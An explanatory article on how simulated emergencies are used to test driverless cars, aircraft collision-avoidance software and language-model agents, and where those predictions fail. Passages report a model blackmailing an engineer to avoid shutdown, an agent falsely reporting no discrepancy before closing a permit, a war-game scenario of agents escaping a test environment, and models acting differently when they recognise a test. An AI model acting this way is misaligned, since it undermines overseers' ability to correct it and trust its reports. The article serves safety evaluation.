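# Simulated emergencies as a way to predict what autonomous systems will do, and where the prediction fails

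## What is a simulated emergency meant to tell us about an autonomous system?

A simulated emergency is an artificial version of a dangerous event, usually run on a computer. Developers or researchers place an autonomous system in it and use what the system does to predict what it would do in a real emergency. The system may be a driverless car, the software that flies an aircraft, or an AI agent that runs on a language model and can read messages and use tools.

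Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, was in Christchurch, New Zealand, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck nearby in 2016, and he later drove past a road it had broken apart. In Robohub's *Robocar news* (2016), he predicted that developers would use photographs like his to rebuild such roads in a simulator and test their cars on them. In a hypothetical test of this kind, the ground shakes, the lane ahead drops away, and the car brakes and stops short of the gap. The developer concludes that the car would also stop short of the gap in a real earthquake.

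A simulated emergency is meant to show what a system will do in a real one, but this inference can fail in several ways. Suppose a self-driving car stops at a crack in a simulated road. The simulated road has to resemble the real one in whatever the car's software responds to, which may include the dust in the air as well as the shape of the crack. The car also has to have stopped by more than luck, so it should still have stopped if the crack had been ten metres nearer. And stopping at a crack is weak evidence of what the car would do at a collapsed bridge.

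### The terms

The car in this example is the *system under test*, meaning the vehicle, controller or AI agent whose behaviour the simulation should predict. The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 34501, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Vocabulary* (2022), uses the phrase more narrowly, for an automated driving system that engineers test with scenarios.

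A *scenario* is a described sequence of situations, events and other actors' actions in which the system must act. ISO 34501 builds scenarios from a series of scenes, which are snapshots of the road and everything on it. The scenes usually include the automated car interacting with its surroundings. In the standard's example, a pedestrian starts to cross, and the car, travelling at a preset speed, should slow down and stop until the pedestrian has reached the other side.

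"Scenario" is also defined in ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on hazards that arise when a vehicle has no broken part but perceives or decides badly. It defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes that unfolds through actions and events, together with the "goals and values" that apply in the situation. The later standard omits the goals and values, though it presents its wording as an editorial rework with the same meaning.

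Goals and values matter a good deal in an emergency. ISO 21448 gives staying between the lane markings as an example of a goal, and putting the safety of pedestrians above avoiding monetary damage as an example of a value. If a road's right-hand lane has fallen down a hillside, the markings lead over the edge. Such goals and values are part of the system's *objective*, which is whatever its developers told or trained it to achieve. An objective can be a reward function (a numerical score that the system is trained to increase), a set of constraints or a written instruction.

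Someone has to decide what counts as success before a simulated emergency can be used to judge a system. In his own answer to the earthquake problem, Templeton wrote that a car that receives an early warning should stop, unless it needs to leave a tsunami zone, in which case it should use its elevation map to find high ground. The right response to the same earthquake therefore depends on where the car is, and a test that counted every stop as a pass would also pass a car that stopped in the path of the tsunami. ISO 34501 lists success criteria among the things a test scenario may contain in addition to its events.

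The *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is designed to work. ISO also includes the vehicle's own state, such as its computing power and how well its sensors can see. A developer can keep a car out of snow by not sending it out in winter. Earthquakes are harder to exclude because they can change the conditions around a car enough to put it outside its domain within thirty seconds, even if it hasn't moved.

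The car then performs its *fallback*, the action a system takes when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping or asking a human. For vehicles, ISO 21448 describes a response that either continues the driving or brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a state that reduces the risk when the trip cannot be completed. UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), which concerns the United Nations' rules for automated driving, uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead.

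Who carries out the fallback depends on the level of automation. At Level 3 on the scale that ISO reproduces, a human user must be ready to take over, while at Levels 4 and 5 the system must handle the fallback itself. Templeton suspected that Comma.ai's driver-assistance software, having never trained on a collapsed road, would fail to find the lane, sound an alert and disengage. That may be tolerable with an alert driver at the wheel, but it would leave a robotaxi with a passenger in the back seat without any fallback.

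In a *closed-loop simulation*, the system's actions change what happens next. The alternative is to replay a recorded drive and note what the software would have done at each moment. This takes fewer resources, but it stops being informative once the software chooses something different from what the original driver did. If a simulated car brakes for a crack in the road, a van behind it has to brake or hit it, and the car's cameras have to show the crack from the car's new position. A replay leaves out these consequences, which account for much of the danger in an emergency.

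*Propensity* is how often a system chooses an action when it could do otherwise, as distinct from whether it is able to take that action. The distinction matters little for a car's emergency brake but a great deal for an agent that writes text. A language model that can write a polite email can probably write a threatening one too, so we learn very little by showing that it can. People want to know how often it writes the threat when it could also have written politely or not written at all.

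### Why simulate

Emergencies are rare, even for a company with a large fleet. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi operator, reported nearly 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving and still described events such as tornadoes as almost impossible to capture at scale in reality. It therefore uses a generative model to produce camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light) for scenes its cars have never encountered. The published clips include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a drive out of a raging fire. None shows an earthquake, and Waymo published no figures on how its driving software performed, so the clips show what the company can simulate but provide hardly any evidence of how its cars would cope.

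It would also be unethical to collapse a street under passengers and other traffic to find out what an autonomous car does, although a developer can dig a trench across a test track.

The third reason to simulate an emergency is to find out which feature of it the system reacted to. This reason gets less attention, though it may be the most important for prediction. A real emergency happens once, with all its features present together. If a car stops during an earthquake, its engineers may be unable to tell whether it reacted to the crack, the shaking or the brake lights of the car in front. In a simulator they can run the same quake again without the car in front. Waymo describes "what if" runs of this sort, for instance to learn whether its software could safely have driven on in a situation where it gave way. An engineer who knows which feature triggered the stop has some idea of what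 will happen when that feature is missing, even in events that nobody has simulated.

Yoshida notes in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that the US aviation regulator requires airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise once every three years. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco left hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in safety, then proposed a similar exercise for the city and its robotaxis to prepare for the next big earthquake. He argued that a live drill exposes assumptions nobody knew they had made, even in details as small as a hospital's phone number. This is an advantage over a computer model, though even a full-scale drill cannot reproduce the earthquake itself.

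Most simulated emergencies test how people respond, including the exercises that AI companies were reportedly running in October 2026. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, citing Axios, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were preparing for the public and political response to a major AI incident. In one of their scenarios, a swarm of agents escaped from an internal testing environment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* draws on the same Axios report, compares the planning to Pentagon war games, and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson describing teams that "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Because the organisers of such an exercise script the escape, participants may learn whether their company could handle one, but they can't learn whether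 the agents would escape.

### What gets simulated

Simulations that do test the system fall into three families, and they differ in what the builders have to imitate.

For vehicles and aircraft, the simulator models physics and traffic: tyres on broken asphalt, an aircraft with a dead engine, other drivers, the light reaching a camera. Engineers know how to measure errors in these models, since they can drive a real car over a kerb and compare the results. ISO 21448 points out that a scene can be modelled completely, with every object in its true place, only in simulation. A car on a road has only its sensor data, which is incomplete and sometimes wrong. A simulator that gives the driving software the true position of every object therefore tests the software's decisions but not its perception, which may be what fails in a dust cloud.

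Builders of simulated emergencies for language-model agents imitate documents, messages and tools. The best-known case involves Claude Opus 4, released by Anthropic in 2025. Holod's *СМИ* (2025), citing Axios and Anthropic's own report, relates that experimenters gave the model fake emails revealing that it would soon be shut down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model tried several times to blackmail him. The emergency in this test threatens the agent itself, and the simulated world is little more than an inbox. An inbox is in one respect easier to imitate than a street, because a fake email reaches the model in the same form as a real one. However, the story in the emails may still not be believable, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

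In a crisis game, researchers give a language model the role of a national leader, describe a confrontation, and let it choose turn by turn among moves such as negotiating, mobilising or attacking, while other models or fixed rules supply the adversary's replies. Each choice affects what happens next, but how it does so depends on the researchers' assumptions about how governments behave. While engineers can check a simulated skid against a test track, researchers have no comparable record of nuclear wars between nuclear-armed states against which to check a simulated one.

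### Three claims of rising strength

People use simulated emergencies to conclude that a behaviour is possible, that it occurs with some frequency, or that it will not occur, often without saying which they mean. To show how these conclusions differ, let *s* be a scenario, *f(s)* the chance that the system fails in that scenario, and *w(s)* the chance that a real emergency takes that form.

A tester can show that a failure is possible by finding one scenario in which *f(s)* is above zero, and a single run can be enough. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving software package, in simulated everyday traffic. In one case a person crossed the street away from any crosswalk, and the software reacted but the run still ended in a collision. The tester does have to rule out that the simulator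 caused the crash, for example through a badly modelled brake, but this is manageable when there is one specific failure to examine. The blackmail result is similar, because "several times" is enough to establish that the model would do it under those conditions, but not how often.

A claim about how often a system will fail requires many simulated runs and an estimate of how often each scenario occurs. The overall failure rate is the sum of *w(s)* × *f(s)* over all scenarios, where *w(s)* is the share of cases in which scenario *s* occurs and *f(s)* is the system's failure rate in that scenario. The simulator can estimate only *f(s)*. The weights *w(s)*, called the *scenario distribution*, must come from another source. In an example with invented numbers, a car fails at 1% of earthquake cracks in clear air and 40% of those in dust. If one crack in ten is dusty, the car fails at 4.9% of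 all cracks. If half are dusty, it fails at 20.5%. The failure rate roughly quadruples because the assumed share of dusty cracks changes, even though the software and simulator are the same.

Published test rates apply to the road only if the road presents the same mix of situations as the test. For example, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) found that Autoware.Universe over-reacted to a vehicle cutting in front of it in 81% of cases, and that in 71% of cases it waited several seconds before moving off after a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user had cleared a crosswalk. Even rates that held in ordinary traffic would be a poor guide to behavior in an earthquake. If failures are rare, measuring their rate also takes a very large number of runs.

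An average can also hide how failures cluster. Koopman asked Yoshida to imagine that 98% of a company's vehicles handle a dead traffic light correctly. With a thousand cars on the road, that leaves about twenty in trouble. But the cars run the same software, and "computer drivers all react the same way", as he put it. So a 2% failure rate might mean twenty stuck cars in every earthquake, or none in forty-nine earthquakes and a thousand in the fiftieth. The average is the same in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to a city's fire department.

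The strongest claim is that a failure will not occur. It requires *f(s)* to be zero, or near enough, in every scenario that could occur, including those missing from the test set. Running the same scenarios more times can reduce uncertainty about them, but it gives no direct information about the others. A developer would need another argument, for example that the untested scenarios resemble the tested ones in every respect that affects the software, or that the fallback is safe whatever has gone wrong. Both arguments are hard to make for an earthquake, where stopping in place, for instance, is the wrong fallback in a tsunami zone.

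ISO 21448 requires a weaker claim from carmakers. It defines safety as the absence of *unreasonable* risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable. One example it gives of a target is a test run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The standard also covers known and unknown scenarios in separate clauses. Developers can test the system's response to known scenarios directly, but they have to estimate how much risk remains from unknown ones.

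## How is an emergency scenario built and run?

Building a simulated emergency starts with choosing a hazard. The hazard has to be more specific than the name of a disaster, because a test designed around one hazard can easily miss another in the same disaster. A hypothetical driverless car carrying two passengers out of a hillside suburb as a wildfire approaches might follow its planned route into the fire. It might also stop in the smoke and block the only road out for everyone behind it, even though stopping is usually a sensible fallback.

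Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, describe how carmakers rank hazards under ISO 26262, a standard on faults in vehicle electronics. Analysts pair an operating situation with a departure from the intended behaviour, then rate the pair by how often the situation arises, how bad the harm could be, and how well the people involved could control it. The wildfire rates high on potential harm and low on control, since passengers in the back seat can't take the wheel. Its frequency is tiny across a national fleet but much higher for cars that serve dry hills in late summer, so a developer who uses the national figure may drop the wildfire from the list.

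### From a sentence to a runnable case

Menzel and colleagues proposed describing scenarios at three levels, because hazard experts need descriptions in words that they can debate, and a simulation can't run until every parameter has a value.

A *functional* scenario describes the emergency in ordinary language. For example, a driverless car carries two passengers through heavy smoke on the only road out of a suburb, while a fire approaches and other residents leave. The experts first have to agree on a vocabulary, because a fire officer and a sensor engineer can mean different things by "heavy smoke".

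A *logical* scenario replaces each term with one or more parameters and gives each parameter a range. The author can also add probabilities for the values and conditions that link the parameters. For the wildfire, with invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Parameter | Range | Five values to test |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility through the smoke | 10–200 m | 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 |
| Distance from fire to road at the start | 50–2,000 m | 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 |
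| Wind speed | 0–80 km/h | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 |
| Traffic on the road out | 0–80 vehicles per km | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 |
| Share of drivers using the oncoming lane | 0–40% | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| Time until a tree falls across the road | 1–20 min | 1, 5, 10, 15, 20 |
| Delay in reaching a remote operator | 0–120 s | 0, 15, 30, 60, 120 |
| Battery charge at the start | 10–90% | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 |

A *concrete* scenario takes one value from every row, with values such as 25 metres of visibility, a fire 500 metres away and a half-full battery. Only a concrete scenario can be run. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of the documentation for a driving-scenario language, adds an *abstract* level between the functional and the logical. A scenario at this level describes the intent, such as "an aggressive cut-in by a large vehicle", in a form that software can read and turn into cases.

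*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "concrete" scenario to clear up confusion in the field. The scenario's writer fixes where every actor is at every moment in a trajectory-level scenario, but only values such as speeds and distances in an attribute-level one, where the simulator calculates the paths. The choice matters a lot in an evacuation, because a van that follows a scripted path can't brake in response to the car ahead.

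The eight parameters at five values each give 5⁸, or 390,625, concrete cases. If each drive lasts ten simulated minutes, running them all once adds up to more than seven years of simulated driving. A ninth parameter with five values, such as the age of the car's map, would raise the total to almost two million cases. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) notes that the count depends on the number of variables, the width of their ranges and the size of the steps between values. The tester chooses the steps, and this grid has no cases with visibility between 50 and 100 metres.

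Some of the cases are physically impossible. A car that travels at 5 km/h for two seconds covers less than three metres, so a scenario that also has it cover ten is inconsistent. ASAM advises writing such dependencies as constraints. Constraints based on common sense are riskier. A tester might rule out any case that combines a fire 50 metres from the road with 200 metres of visibility, which would remove 15,625 cases. But a steady wind can blow the smoke away from the road, and these may be the cases in which the car drives on when it should turn back.

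Testers can't run every combination of values, so they have to select some. Menzel and colleagues mention methods for grouping values the system should treat alike, testing the edges of each range, and combining values so that fewer tests are needed. They add that this approach offers no way to decide how much coverage is enough. Testers can also use an algorithm to search the combinations for failures.

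### The other people on the road

ISO's vocabulary standard calls anything that changes during a scenario a dynamic entity. A tree is normally static, but it becomes dynamic in a test where it falls over. The builder needs a model for every dynamic entity. In a wildfire scenario, these include the fire, the smoke, any falling tree and the other people, who are the hardest to model.

Simulated drivers have usually followed fixed rules, such as keeping a distance, braking for obstacles and taking the shortest way out, but real evacuees turn back for a relative or follow a neighbour. Researchers have therefore started to use language models to decide what simulated people do. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, tried this with a university's emergency-preparedness team. Over about sixteen months, they built a simulation of the graduation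 ceremony in the university's stadium, expanding it from 100 simulated people to about 13,000. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decided what each person wanted to do and wrote their messages to each other, while a rule-based controller moved them and kept them from walking through one another.

The officials distrusted the first version, which showed misinformation spreading online after a lockdown notice, because they had nothing to check it against. They came to trust later versions after a simulated crowd leaving under ordinary conditions took about as long as the real one, roughly 20 minutes. The team used that result as a baseline for simulating severe weather and a bomb threat. In the severe-weather runs, opening an unused exit cut the time for 80% of the crowd to leave by 23%, while repositioning the volunteers made little difference. The university adopted new guidance for its volunteers and separate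 procedures for different emergencies, and began a feasibility review of opening the exit.

Li and colleagues say the simulation was useful for training and planning, not for forecasting. They could compare it only with a routine exit, and they never observed the crowd under a real threat. The officials' trust in the simulation carried over from the calm exit to the bomb threat, but a model could reproduce a cheerful crowd walking to the car park and still be wrong about a frightened one.

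They also found that fluent, believable behaviour was a liability when the simulated surroundings had too little detail, because it made the simulation look more relevant than it was. The same warning applies to the wildfire scenario, where a language model could generate a resident's decision to turn back for her father and a rule-based controller could steer her car. If she would really have abandoned the car in the road, the simulation hasn't tested how the driverless car behind her would respond to that.

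### What the car sees, and what counts as a pass

The builder next decides what information reaches the system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes around it may be clear, but the part of the software that interprets camera images can still signal the car to turn around or take another route. If a simulator supplied only lanes and obstacles, the car would not get this signal and would probably drive past the fire.

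The tester has to choose the available actions with the same care. If the simulator doesn't let the car cross a solid line or call a remote operator, the car will sit behind the fallen tree, and the tester will blame the driving software for a limit of the simulator.

For a language-model agent, the builder directly specifies what the agent is shown and what is withheld. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing such agents, gives the agent its task, its level of authority, the visible state of the environment, the conversation so far, the tools it can call, and the results of those calls. It withholds the hidden risk and the judge's criteria.

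According to Menzel and colleagues, a concrete scenario becomes a test case only when someone adds the expected behaviour. The part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* on generating test cases likewise requires expected results, along with the test's objective, inputs, steps and platform. For the wildfire, the expected behaviour might be that the car gets its passengers to a named refuge before the fire cuts the road, without a collision, and never blocks the road for more than 30 seconds. The tester sets this standard, which may differ from the car's own objective.

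The tester should set the rule for judging the car's behaviour before the first run. Suppose the car stops for 40 seconds to let an ambulance through. A tester who writes the rule afterwards can call this courtesy or obstruction, whichever is more welcome. ISO 26262 allows for such cases by calling for the expected behaviour "including acceptable variations", but the tester still has to list the variations in advance.

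At scale, software applies the rule. Waymo uses a model called the Critic to flag poor driving and give feedback on driving quality. The Critic, the simulator and the driving software all derive from one underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength because improving that model helps all three, but they could also share its errors. If the underlying model represents smoke incorrectly, the simulator may render it wrongly, the driving software may misinterpret it, and the Critic may fail to flag the problem.

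Jia and colleagues use a similar arrangement, in which GPT-5.4 expands the scenarios, builds the tools, plays the user who pressures the agent, and is the main judge of the result. They compared its verdicts with those of three other models and human reviewers. These comparisons can reveal unusual verdicts, but they can't add scenarios that GPT-5.4 didn't generate.

### Repeating and logging

One run of a concrete case is not enough if anything in it is random, such as another driver's choices or the wording a language model produces. A car that fails a case one time in twenty will pass twenty runs in a row about 36% of the time. Running every case in the wildfire grid twenty times would take 7.8 million runs, so with a fixed amount of computing, more runs of each case means fewer cases tested.

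Jia and colleagues prioritized covering many scenarios over repeating each one. They ran each agent through 1,072 scenarios, once with a prompt that expressed trust in the agent and once with a prompt that warned it about risks, for a total of 2,144 episodes per agent. A single run per scenario and prompt is enough to compare agents across the whole set, but it gives little evidence of how reliably an agent fails in any particular scenario.

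The log should let an engineer rebuild the run. For the car, it should include at least the software version, the random seed (the number the simulator uses to generate its random choices), the sensor data and every actor's movements. Without them, nobody can tell whether a car that crashed in the smoke failed to detect the tree or detected it and braked too late.

One of Jia and colleagues' episodes shows why it helps to log an agent's actions as well as its final message. The agent handles a building permit whose summary lists every inspection as passed, although the original records show that the fire-safety inspection still has to be repeated. A simulated user presses the agent to keep things moving. The agent opens the original records, writes that it found no blocking discrepancy, and closes the permit. Someone who read only the final message might think the agent had trusted a bad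 summary, but the log shows that it had retrieved the record contradicting the summary before it closed the permit.

### Where scenarios come from

Testers draw scenarios from recorded events, from experts and, increasingly, from generative models.

Engineers can base scenarios on recorded events, which have the advantage that they really happened. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers find concrete scenarios in the recording of a highway test drive, then assign each to a logical scenario whose ranges it fits or create a new logical scenario. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) applies this idea to a set of highway recordings, extracting cases relevant to a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. Engineers can also create many tests from a single accident. ASAM advises them to work out which relations made the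 collision dangerous, keep those, and vary the rest.

This source has fairly obvious limits for a wildfire. Ordinary highway recordings contain no evacuations, and an incident report may give the minute when the road closed but not the visibility at each bend. Recordings of human drivers also show how other people respond to a human driver, and an evacuating neighbour might treat a car with an empty front seat quite differently. Waymo similarly writes that neither simulation nor human driving can reproduce the range of situations and reactions its cars meet when they drive alone.

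Expert hazard analysis can cover events that no one has recorded. In one project that Menzel and colleagues cite, analysts combined every element of the scene with descriptions of functional failures. They could do so because the system, an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on a highway's hard shoulder, had a narrow task. Menzel and colleagues consider a complete set of requirements impossible for higher levels of automation.

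Experts also leave out things they know well. In the early discussions with Li and colleagues, none of the university's officials mentioned that students would look for their families. One official brought this up after seeing a simulation without families. At the real ceremony, where more than half of the people there were relatives or friends, these reunions caused the worst congestion. If people who run the event every year can omit its largest group, a panel on wildfires will probably omit something too.

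### Scenarios written by models

*Generative models* may be able to produce events that have never been recorded and that no expert has listed. The most ambitious example for vehicles is the Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, which produced the tornado and flood clips. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data in the format of Waymo's own sensors.

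Engineers can control the model by specifying the car's driving actions, as in Waymo's "what if" runs; by arranging the road, traffic lights and other road users; or by describing the weather, time of day or a whole scene in words. The model also converts ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers this its most realistic mode because the scene comes from real footage. Dashcam videos from past evacuations would be an obvious starting point for the wildfire case.

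Simulating a fire evacuation remains difficult for two reasons. First, Waymo says that quality becomes harder to keep stable the longer a simulation runs. A more efficient version of the model handles longer scenes, but an evacuation can take far longer than a negotiation in a narrow lane. Second, the model learned about fire mainly from video, so it has to infer how smoke scatters the lidar's laser light. Waymo's announcement does not compare the simulated lidar with real measurements in smoke, so a convincing image of a fire may come with incorrect lidar data.

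Language models write scenarios as text, which makes their errors easier to spot. In *What Will Happen Next*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to narrate a self-driving trip step by step. It described a car that could drive 500 kilometres with 5% of its battery left, and a pedestrian crossing on a highway. To fix such errors, they check each event against a store of facts and each step against the one before, then have the model rewrite whatever fails. In tests on urban rail emergencies, this raised factual consistency by about 7% and logical consistency by about 8% over a baseline.

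ForesightSafety-SAGE gives the model less freedom in writing scenarios. Jia and colleagues divide the risks into sixteen subcategories, such as being misled by false context or exceeding one's authority. For each they write a specification, called a scenario family, which sets out how the failure happens, what a safe and a risky course of action would look like, which tools are available and how the judge should decide. Human experts then write seven complete scenarios per family, which GPT-5.4 uses as seeds to generate 100 candidates. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, helps to score the candidates. The selection process keeps 60 and limits how many can share a domain, theme or pattern of tool use. This gives 67 scenarios per family and 1,072 in total. People wrote 112 of these in full and spot-checked a sample of the other 960.

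This machinery is needed because a simpler method works badly. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) first considered putting all their requirements in one long prompt and sampling from it many times. The scenarios tended to be shallow or unrealistic, and they fell into a small set of patterns even when the researchers raised the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random. They were also hard to repair, since one flaw ran through the whole text. The researchers observed this while building a benchmark, not in a controlled experiment. It still matters when counting scenarios as evidence, because a thousand generated wildfires that all consist of smoke, a stalled car and a fallen tree provide little more evidence than one.

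Chen and colleagues instead assembled each scenario in stages. They first chose the agent's role, its problem, a fact that might tempt it, and one harmless and one harmful solution. They then added the background, message logs and working tools. A program discarded near-duplicates, and a model rejected any scenario that failed one of five quality checks, including realism. This left 1,396 of 2,500 candidates (56%) in one set and 8,720 of 20,000 (44%) in a larger one. The lower share may mean that the generator produced more near-duplicates as it went on, but the larger set also covered more types of risk, and the figures don't separate duplicates from other rejections.

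The duplicate filter compares only the scenarios' backgrounds, so it would count a chemical plant and a hospital as different even if the agent faced the same choice in both. The 8,720 backgrounds may therefore contain far fewer distinct emergencies.

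## How are rare failures found, and how likely are they?

If an agent passed all 8,720 scenarios in Chen and colleagues' larger set, and the scenarios really were independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,900. This figure comes from the *rule of three*, under which the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure.

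The rule follows from a short calculation. A system that fails with probability *p* passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we set this to 5% and solve for *p*, we get roughly 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with a failure rate above 3/*n* would pass all *n* trials less than one time in twenty.

To show that a car fails in fewer than one emergency in a million, a developer therefore needs about three million runs without a failure. At ten simulated minutes per run, as in the wildfire evacuation, that is 57 years of driving. A million clean runs are not enough, because a car with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would complete them without failing 37% of the time. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs. If engineers then fix the fault, they should strictly start counting again, because the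 software has changed.

The rule also assumes that the tester draws runs at random from the situations the car will meet. The wildfire grid breaks this assumption because a tester picked its values at fixed steps. Even if a car passed all 390,625 cases, dividing three by 390,625 would not bound its failure rate in real fires.

Testers who can't run millions of simulations have to make failures more frequent. They can search for failures directly, or sample dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

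### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. If probability didn't matter, a simulated crash would be easy to find, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane too late for any driving software to avoid it.

The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, software that monitors nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold level. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS, and the researchers were on the team that checked the new one. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

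In each run, a learning algorithm acts as the system's adversary. At every time step it chooses a disturbance, which can be anything random in the simulation, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another pilot. The system responds, the simulator moves on one step, and the adversary receives a score. The run ends with a failure or at a time limit. The adversary then tries again, often thousands of times, and shifts towards choices that led to higher totals. The score works as follows:

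- At each step before the end, the adversary receives log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the simulator's model gives to the chosen disturbance.
- If the run ends in a failure, the adversary receives a fixed bonus, *R*.
- If the run ends without a failure, the adversary loses *d*, the distance by which the system escaped one. For aircraft, *d* is how far apart they were at their closest.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the step scores add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. For example, three events with a probability of 0.1 each together contribute −6.9, while one event with a probability of 0.00001 contributes −11.5. If both sequences end in a crash, the adversary learns to choose the three events because that sequence is more likely. The bonus must outweigh such differences, or the adversary would learn to produce a very likely flight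 in which nothing goes wrong. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure, since a run that ended with the aircraft 600 feet apart is a better starting point than one that ended with them two miles apart. The score does not account for how severe a failure is.

The researchers received ACAS X as a compiled program and could not see its internal state. The adversary therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator rather than gusts and turns directly. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising moment and try different seeds from there.

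The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. With the same computing time, plain random simulation found none in two-aircraft encounters. In one case, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In another, three aircraft received conflicting messages from a scheme that coordinates aircraft in pairs. The software issued all three the same climb rate, and they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this flaw, which suggests that the search finds real problems.

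The 18% is not a collision rate, because the researchers started from positions likely to lead to a near collision and gave the adversary 2,000 attempts at each encounter. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000, a fifth lower than TCAS's. The other 82 encounters are also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues point out that when a search finds no failure, the failure may be impossible from that starting position, or the algorithm may have missed it.

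The search can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the adversary when ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They kept the ten best sequences from each of 2,700 starting positions, and 28 of these 27,000 sequences made only ACAS X fail. When they reversed the roles, 39 sequences made only TCAS fail. A developer could use the same comparison after a software update to look for emergencies that the old version handled and the new one does not.

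"Most probable" here means most probable in the simulator. The researchers based their model of pilots' intended flying on a large body of US radar data, but their simulated pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, and the sensors had no noise. Some of the near collisions involved a sudden steep climb or dive towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these to be even rarer than the model implied, because real pilots receive earlier traffic alerts that the simulator left out. They could make this correction because people know a great deal about how pilots fly, and far less is known about how residents drive when fleeing a fire.

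*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes adaptive stress testing in a general form, with the aircraft software as one example. According to FleetOwner's *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer*, the truck developer Torc also uses the method to disturb the sensor information that reaches its path-planning software and check that the software still finds a safe path.

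### Estimating how often failures happen

Even if a search finds the most probable route to a failure, a thousand less probable routes may matter more in total. *Importance sampling* estimates the total, which is each scenario's frequency times its failure rate, *w(s)* × *f(s)*, added up over all scenarios. Instead of drawing scenarios from *w*, the tester draws them from another distribution, *q*, that contains more of the dangerous ones, and then corrects each result:

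estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *f(sᵢ)* × *w(sᵢ)* / *q(sᵢ)*

In a single run, *f(sᵢ)* is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it did not. If *q* makes a scenario a thousand times as common as it really is, a failure in that scenario counts for a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a car fails whenever a random disturbance, such as an error in judging the distance to a fallen tree, exceeds 4. If the disturbance follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the car fails in about 3.2 of every 100,000 runs. Estimating that rate by plain sampling with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or 3.2 million runs.

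Now the tester draws the disturbance from a normal distribution centred on 4. About half of the runs fail, and a failure at disturbance *x* gets the weight e^(8 − 4*x*). A failure at 4.1 counts as 0.0002 of a failure, and one at 5 counts as 0.000006. The tester needs about 450 runs to reach the same precision, fewer by a factor of 7,000.

However, the weights are only correct if the disturbance follows the assumed distribution. Suppose it instead follows a Student *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but produces extreme values far more often. The true failure rate is then about 1.4%, some 440 times the test's estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000. The tester still gets that estimate, with a standard error of 10%, because the test never uses the real disturbance. The standard error measures only random sampling error. More runs would reduce it, but the result would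 still be an estimate for the assumed distribution.

| What really happens | True failure rate | Typical result of the 450-run test |
|---|---|---|
| The disturbance is standard normal | 0.0032% | 0.0032% |
| It is standard normal, but the car also fails below −4 | 0.0063% | 0.0032% |
| It follows the *t* distribution, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 | 0.31% | 0.0032% |
| It follows the *t* distribution | 1.4% | 0.0032% |

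Part of the 440-fold gap arises because this *t* distribution is wider, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. But even when we rescale it to match the normal distribution's standard deviation, the true rate is nearly 100 times the estimate.

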